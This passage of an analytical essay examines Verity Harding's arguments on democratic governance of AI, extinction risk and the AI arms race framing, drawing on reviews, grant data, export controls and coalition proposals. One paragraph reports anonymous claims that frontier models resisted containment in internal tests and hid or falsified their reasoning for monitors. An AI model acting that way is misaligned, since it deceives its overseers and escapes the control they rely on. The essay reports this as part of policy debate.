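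Private ownership is a more serious difference. Governments ran the space race and could bind their own agencies by signing a treaty. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the American government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. Chesterman argues that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but lack the leverage to do it, while the companies, which have the leverage, have no interest in using it. Harding's internet chapters show that she knows this, but they contain no case of a democracy restraining companies of this size.

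AI also develops faster. Britain took twelve years after Louise Brown's birth to pass a law. A law drafted for the AI systems of 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, would have been badly out of date twelve years later, in 2026. Harding could reply that the Outer Space Treaty came before the moon landing, and that the lesson is to agree something simple early. For many uses of AI, however, the chance to do so has already passed.

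Copying also makes enforcement harder. An embryo laboratory needs trained staff and equipment, and an inspector can visit it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. This objection is weaker for training the largest models, which requires data centres that are difficult to hide.

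Critics can also object to how Harding chose her cases. A study of successes can show that democratic steering is possible, but not how often it works or why it succeeds or fails. Her 2020 plan included the European ban on genetically modified crops, which would have been a useful contrast because public resistance blocked the technology instead of guiding it. Another book in Chesterman's review, by the historian Waqar Zaidi, describes failed campaigns to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. The Irish Tech News article *AI Needs You* cites climate change, where repeated warnings have not been enough. The objection is only partly fair, since the chapter on surveillance hardly describes a success. The published version of Chesterman's essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), suggests that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example of control, and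 public utilities a better example of spreading benefits. Harding considers the comparison with nuclear arms control counterproductive.

The cases are also in tension with the title. Chesterman notices a "great man" strand in the book, in which success depends on Warnock, Thatcher, Gore and three presidents. Harding said in 2020 that her most obvious early finding was the importance of political leadership. Fernandez Rysavy (2025), in *Review of AI Needs You*, reads the same cases as models of inclusive consensus-building rather than top-down rule. The Warnock inquiry supports both readings, since hundreds of people wrote in but a group of sixteen decided. If leadership is necessary, the book's diagnosis is discouraging, because Harding writes that the political will to lead on AI is missing. Chesterman thinks the situation has worsened since, and cites President Trump's reversal of his predecessor's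 executive order on AI safety.

Harding's general reply is that people have managed great technological change before and that she is "really confident that we can do it again". The cases support the weaker claim that democracies can set limits on a new technology when leaders want them and the limits are simple, preferably before anyone has much to lose. Leaders' willingness can change at an election, and acting before anyone has much to lose gets harder each year.

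### What Harding asks for

The book ends with four aims for AI, which correspond roughly to its four historical chapters. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, the aims are that AI should be peaceful in intent, accept limits, serve purpose rather than profit, and rest on public trust.

Harding wants readers to form opinions about AI and be willing to express them. She argues that nobody needs technical knowledge to judge whether a school or a court should use AI, and that describing AI as too complex for outsiders keeps people away. According to a review on the news platform Nordot, she suggests writing to elected representatives, talking to school officials and joining a union. Aylett, oddly, complains that the book never mentions the labour movement. Joining a union is probably the strongest of the three suggestions, because organised people have leverage that individual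 users lack. Chesterman gives the example of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which sought to stop studios from replacing writers with AI.

Harding wants governments to set limits on how AI is used, starting with surveillance, and the United States in particular to lead, as it did on space. She asks companies to put purpose before profit and to accept that their view of the world may be wrong, a willingness she found rare in the technology industry. The book doesn't offer a proposal as exact as Warnock's, which had a stated limit, a penalty and a body to enforce it.

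### Reviews

Reviewers mostly liked the history. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes two of them, though publishers choose the most favorable lines. Gaby Hinsliff in the Guardian found the book timely and agreed that the public should have a say. Sue Halpern in the New York Review of Books called it "eminently readable". Library Journal praised the book as a call to action but warned librarians that it does not explain how AI works.

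The Nordot reviewer complained that the history takes up most of the book and leaves little room for what the title promises. Harding had described the historical examples as the bulk of the book in the podcast interview that Marshall wrote up. The reviewer also found no meaningful plan for government oversight and nothing on taxing technology companies or on AI's demand for electricity, and attributed these gaps to a Silicon Valley habit of staying positive. The complaint about the missing plan is fair, but the charge of staying positive is less fair, since the same review quotes Harding as writing of Silicon Valley that "Greed is winning".

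Some of the endorsements came from people with ties to Harding or to the industry. Coyle, who had helped to start the project, called the book essential reading. Nick Clegg, Harding's former boss, recommended it as a reminder "that revolutionary technologies can be developed responsibly". He was then president of global affairs at Meta, an AI developer with a direct interest in how governments regulate the technology. He might have found it harder to endorse a proposal that included a limit and a penalty, though his praise does not show that the book is soft on companies like Meta.

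## Extinction, present harms and the arms race

While Harding was writing *AI Needs You*, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 revived an old debate over existential risk. She thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. In 2026 she separately argued against describing AI development as an arms race that either the United States or China must win. In both arguments she holds that frightening language about AI is itself harmful.

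### "Beware the Squirrel"

In *Beware the Squirrel* (2023), a guest post for Sam Freedman's newsletter, Harding wrote that she had watched people tell scary stories about AI since at least 2016 and had thought them "largely confined to the fringe". She said she had left DeepMind a couple of years before the post. She attributed the stories' revival to ChatGPT, which its makers had designed to feel like texting a person. This may explain why the fear spread, but it has no bearing on whether it is justified.

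Harding's main argument starts from a flat prediction that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, will not cause human extinction. She says that nobody has clearly explained how it could happen in the physical world, that there is little or no evidence for it, and that many AI experts reject the idea.

Harding also argues that technology companies spend far less on ethics and safety than on building and selling AI, so philanthropists and governments need to pay for independent research that can act as a check on the companies. Those funds are finite, so a funder who decides that extinction matters most will have less to spend on urgent problems. She rejected the reply that society can worry about both at once, because she thinks the competition for money is zero-sum.

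She still feared that people would use AI for jobs it cannot do, for decisions that should be left to human judgement, or in ways that upend the social contract between a democratic government and its citizens. The software for predicting reoffending that she and Legassick had cited at DeepMind is a fair example, since it was unreliable and influenced decisions that belong to a judge. None of these fears depends on her prediction about extinction.

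### Has anyone explained how?

Thirteen days after the essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, the head of Harding's former employer, DeepMind, and his colleague Lila Ibrahim signed it, publicly endorsing the worry that Harding called a distraction. Ibrahim told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that any figure for the risk more exact than "not zero" would be a guess.

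A signature does not explain how extinction would happen, however, and DeepMind's own work partly supports Harding on this point. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, reported that the company's long safety paper listed existential risks as clear examples of severe harm but did not specify how AI might cause extinction.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, has been more concrete. He fears that an AI would engineer a lethal virus, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. His frequent collaborator Yann LeCun finds discussions of existential risk ridiculous. Harding was therefore right that some experts reject the risk, though others of the same standing accept it. Bengio's scenario at least includes a physical means of killing people, but it leaves open how an AI would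 get the virus made and whether any virus could kill everyone.

A missing explanation also probably shows less than Harding wants it to. In her essay, she recalls AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Someone who knew how strong the program was could have predicted Lee's defeat without being able to name a single winning move. The comparison is imperfect because Go has fixed rules and AlphaGo could only play Go. But it shows that not knowing the method is a reason for uncertainty, and Harding expressed more certainty than that with the words "are not going to".

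The evidence since then is mostly about an earlier step, whether people can control very capable systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether the problem was fixable, and some wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back even at a cost.

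The sources were anonymous, but some researchers have spoken under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic to warn about the danger. Critics suspect such companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that only large firms can afford. That motive is less likely to apply to a researcher who quits than to a chief executive. Axios admitted that the warnings were too vague to check.

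Hubinger's 10% is a judgement that nobody can derive from the test results, and a model that escapes its restrictions in a laboratory is still far from being able to end humanity. But the loss of control that Harding treated as a film plot in 2023 is now a practical problem for the people who build these systems, and her certainty looks hard to defend.

### Does worry about extinction cost other causes money?

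Grants made before and after the burst of publicity in spring 2023 offer a rough test of the claim about funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group concerned with present harms, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work, without saying how soon they would spend it.

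Public attention to present harms also held up, with Google searches for the best-known critics of those harms and their organisations mostly staying level or rising during and after the months when extinction was in the news. Interest in AI and copyright may have fallen slightly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers.

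Britain's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, fits Harding's complaint better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

This evidence covers less than a year, and grants can take many months to arrange. The totals rose, but the Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more without the talk of extinction. Still, Harding presented the trade-off as a plain fact, and the early figures show no sign of it. Her own premise about company budgets also suggests that work on present harms loses more money to products than to research on extinction. If product teams receive many times what ethics and safety teams get, moving a small share of product spending to work on present harms would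 help more than moving the entire budget for extinction research.

Her argument also had support in industry. Nick Clegg, by then at Meta, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. A company that sells AI has reasons to prefer a debate about particular uses to one about whether it should build the next model. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Harding later raised a similar question about the motives of people who talk of an arms race.

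### The case against the arms race framing

Harding now makes that case at Cambridge, through AIxGEO. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by academics, former ministers and others. (WIRED called the book "Reframing the AI Arms Race".) An earlier, shorter edition was the basis for a meeting at Jesus College that January.

Harding argues that competition between countries is inevitable but that calling it an arms race is counterproductive, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which announced the book. In an undated interview, The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, she had acknowledged "some truth" in the arms race story.

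In a June interview with Khalili (2026), *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, Harding explained where she thinks the arms race framing came from. Some people sincerely believed that AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so democracies should control it. Opponents of regulation found it useful to say that rules would let China win. ChatGPT then brought AI to everyone's attention while the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had people thinking about borders and weapons, and commentators compared the situation to the Cold War.

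She probably dates the arms race framing too late. In her own 2023 essay, she recalls that in 2017 Xi Jinping announced his aim of making China the leading AI power by 2030, and that Vladimir Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world. By 2021 the idea of an AI arms race was common enough for Scharre (2021) to argue against it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. ChatGPT seems to have spread a framing that already existed when she was briefing politicians for DeepMind.

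Harding thinks the arms race framing is self-fulfilling because leaders act on it. A leader who believes in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or to help anyone else. The rival sees this and does the same, which appears to confirm the original belief. Since AI has no finish line, neither side can ever relax. In her essay for the collection, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she wrote that the only rule becomes "Don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Scharre had described a similar danger in military AI. He thought there was no arms race, but that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

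There is some evidence of such pressure. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported Hassabis's view that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after the company held out on safety grounds, and that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours. But companies would have reason to want defence contracts whatever China did. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), suggests that people may be mistaking a fight between companies over market share for one between nations.

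Harding says the laboratories are complicit, because if AI is uniquely powerful, only they can claim to have the answer. The record on lobbying supports her. According to Lawfare, advertisements supporting a ten-year ban on US state AI laws warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale AI, took out the day after attending President Trump's inauguration. It told the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang stood to gain if the government believed him, though he could still have been right.

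If countries continue this way, Harding expects governments to take excessive, centralised control of AI. The systems would be less safe and useful, because states would have lost the habit of working together on security, food or disease. Smaller countries would become "vassal states" of one superpower or the other. She wants leaders to think instead of the space race, during which two rivals still agreed on the Outer Space Treaty.

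### Is the rivalry real?

Many people think the danger lies in the rivalry itself and that describing it differently would not change it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the point that the United States and China invest so much in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. On this view, a government that held back would be trusting its rival to do the same, and it could not easily check. Inspectors who can count missiles in a silo would struggle to tell what is being trained in a data centre. If one side is going to lead anyway, supporters of this position would rather it were a democracy. According to a hostile essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a version of this position.

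Governments behave as if the stakes were high. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the United States has cut China off from the software engineers use to design chips. It has also applied export controls to an American company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that officials were worried about misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and Anthropic restored access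 worldwide. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Harding sees the order as a symptom of the arms race framing and a sign that the worst case is taking shape. It supports her fears about dependence better than her theory of the cause. Officials who feared that a hostile army would misuse a powerful model would probably have restricted it even if nobody had spoken of an arms race. The order also treated customers in London and Tokyo the same as those in Beijing, which doesn't fit a contest between democracies and autocracies, though a blanket ban is also the quickest kind to write. Coyle points out that the US government has repeatedly reversed its policy on selling chips abroad, and a country that believed it was in a race for survival would surely have been more consistent.

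Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply more directly to those who want to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about surviving. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead. A rival facing permanent defeat might start a war to prevent it, developers might lose control of a system they had rushed, and the winner's own democracy might not survive so much concentrated power. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast may not be worthwhile even for a country that cares only about itself.

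### What a coalition of middle powers could do

Harding's own proposal is a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have significant influence in AI. The example she gave Khalili consisted of Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom. Canada would contribute critical minerals, India its huge number of users, and Britain its researchers and start-ups. Together they would have more bargaining power and a larger market than any of them alone, and would not need to align with a superpower.

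This is compatible with what governments call sovereign AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. Harding says this capacity in Europe and Britain is "really, really important". She objects only to the idea that each country could build everything itself, from chips to finished models. She says even the United States and China cannot do that.

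The members would have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon, according to Liu, who works on the same Cambridge project. But neither the Netherlands nor Germany is on Harding's list, which she offered only as an illustration. Such threats also lose force over time. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, another prospective member of Harding's coalition, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers.

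Her six would also need to act together, but so far middle powers have mostly cooperated on narrower matters. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* finds that technology agreements among them are increasing rapidly. But they failed to issue a joint statement when war broke out in the Gulf in 2026, and Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) expects most of their cooperation to stay within particular sectors. Even allies suspicious of Washington tend to sign up to its frameworks when nobody else offers one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. The EU signed in late June 2026, the same month as the order against Anthropic, after France had at first opposed it.

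Harding's colleague Aleksei Turobov is more hopeful. His *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20. He found them converging on the same goals, such as algorithmic accountability and data protection, by different methods, though he had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. This is useful evidence that countries outside the two superpowers already share an agenda. But agreeing on goals is easy, and none of these documents could have kept Anthropic's models running on 12 June.

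A coalition might achieve more on security. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that the alarm over Mythos has given middle powers a rare chance to prepare jointly for a crisis, starting from an existing network that shares information about AI risks. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can lead in using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. They would need reliable access to the best models, so any guarantees a coalition could negotiate would help.

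The forum post *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes a rival strategy based on a much higher estimate of what AI will do. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States could end up producing nearly all the world's output. It advises democracies such as Britain and Japan to exploit America's need for their help against China while that need lasts. If this forecast is right, Harding's coalition would be bargaining with minerals and market size that the United States might soon not need. If AI turns out more like electricity, as Coyle expects, six large economies would keep their leverage for decades.

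### Do her two arguments fit together?

Harding's objections in 2023 and 2026 fit together well in one respect. People who describe AI as a power that could end humanity make it sound like a weapon, and governments want to control weapons and deny them to rivals. Harding named sincere fear of the technology as one source of the arms race framing. She can therefore say that in 2026 she was objecting to the consequences of the exaggeration she had criticized in 2023.

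But her first argument takes away the best support for her second. Two rivals have the strongest reason to hold back when a danger threatens them both, and an AI system that nobody can control is the clearest example. Nuclear war was such a danger for American and Soviet leaders. Without the danger of uncontrollable AI, Harding has to persuade Washington and Beijing with the benefits of joint work on food and disease, which a government that thinks it is winning may decide it can do without. She can still appeal to two of the three dangers in Katzke and Futerman's argument, war between great powers and damage to democracy, though both are somewhat less convincing if AI will never be powerful enough to be worth fighting over.

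It is unclear whether Harding still holds her 2023 view. In the WIRED interview she said the race makes systems less safe and did not mention extinction. She could remove most of the tension by saying that extinction is unlikely instead of ruling it out. She could keep her fears about courts, surveillance and dependent states, and could then cite the warnings from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own staff as a reason for governments to cooperate.
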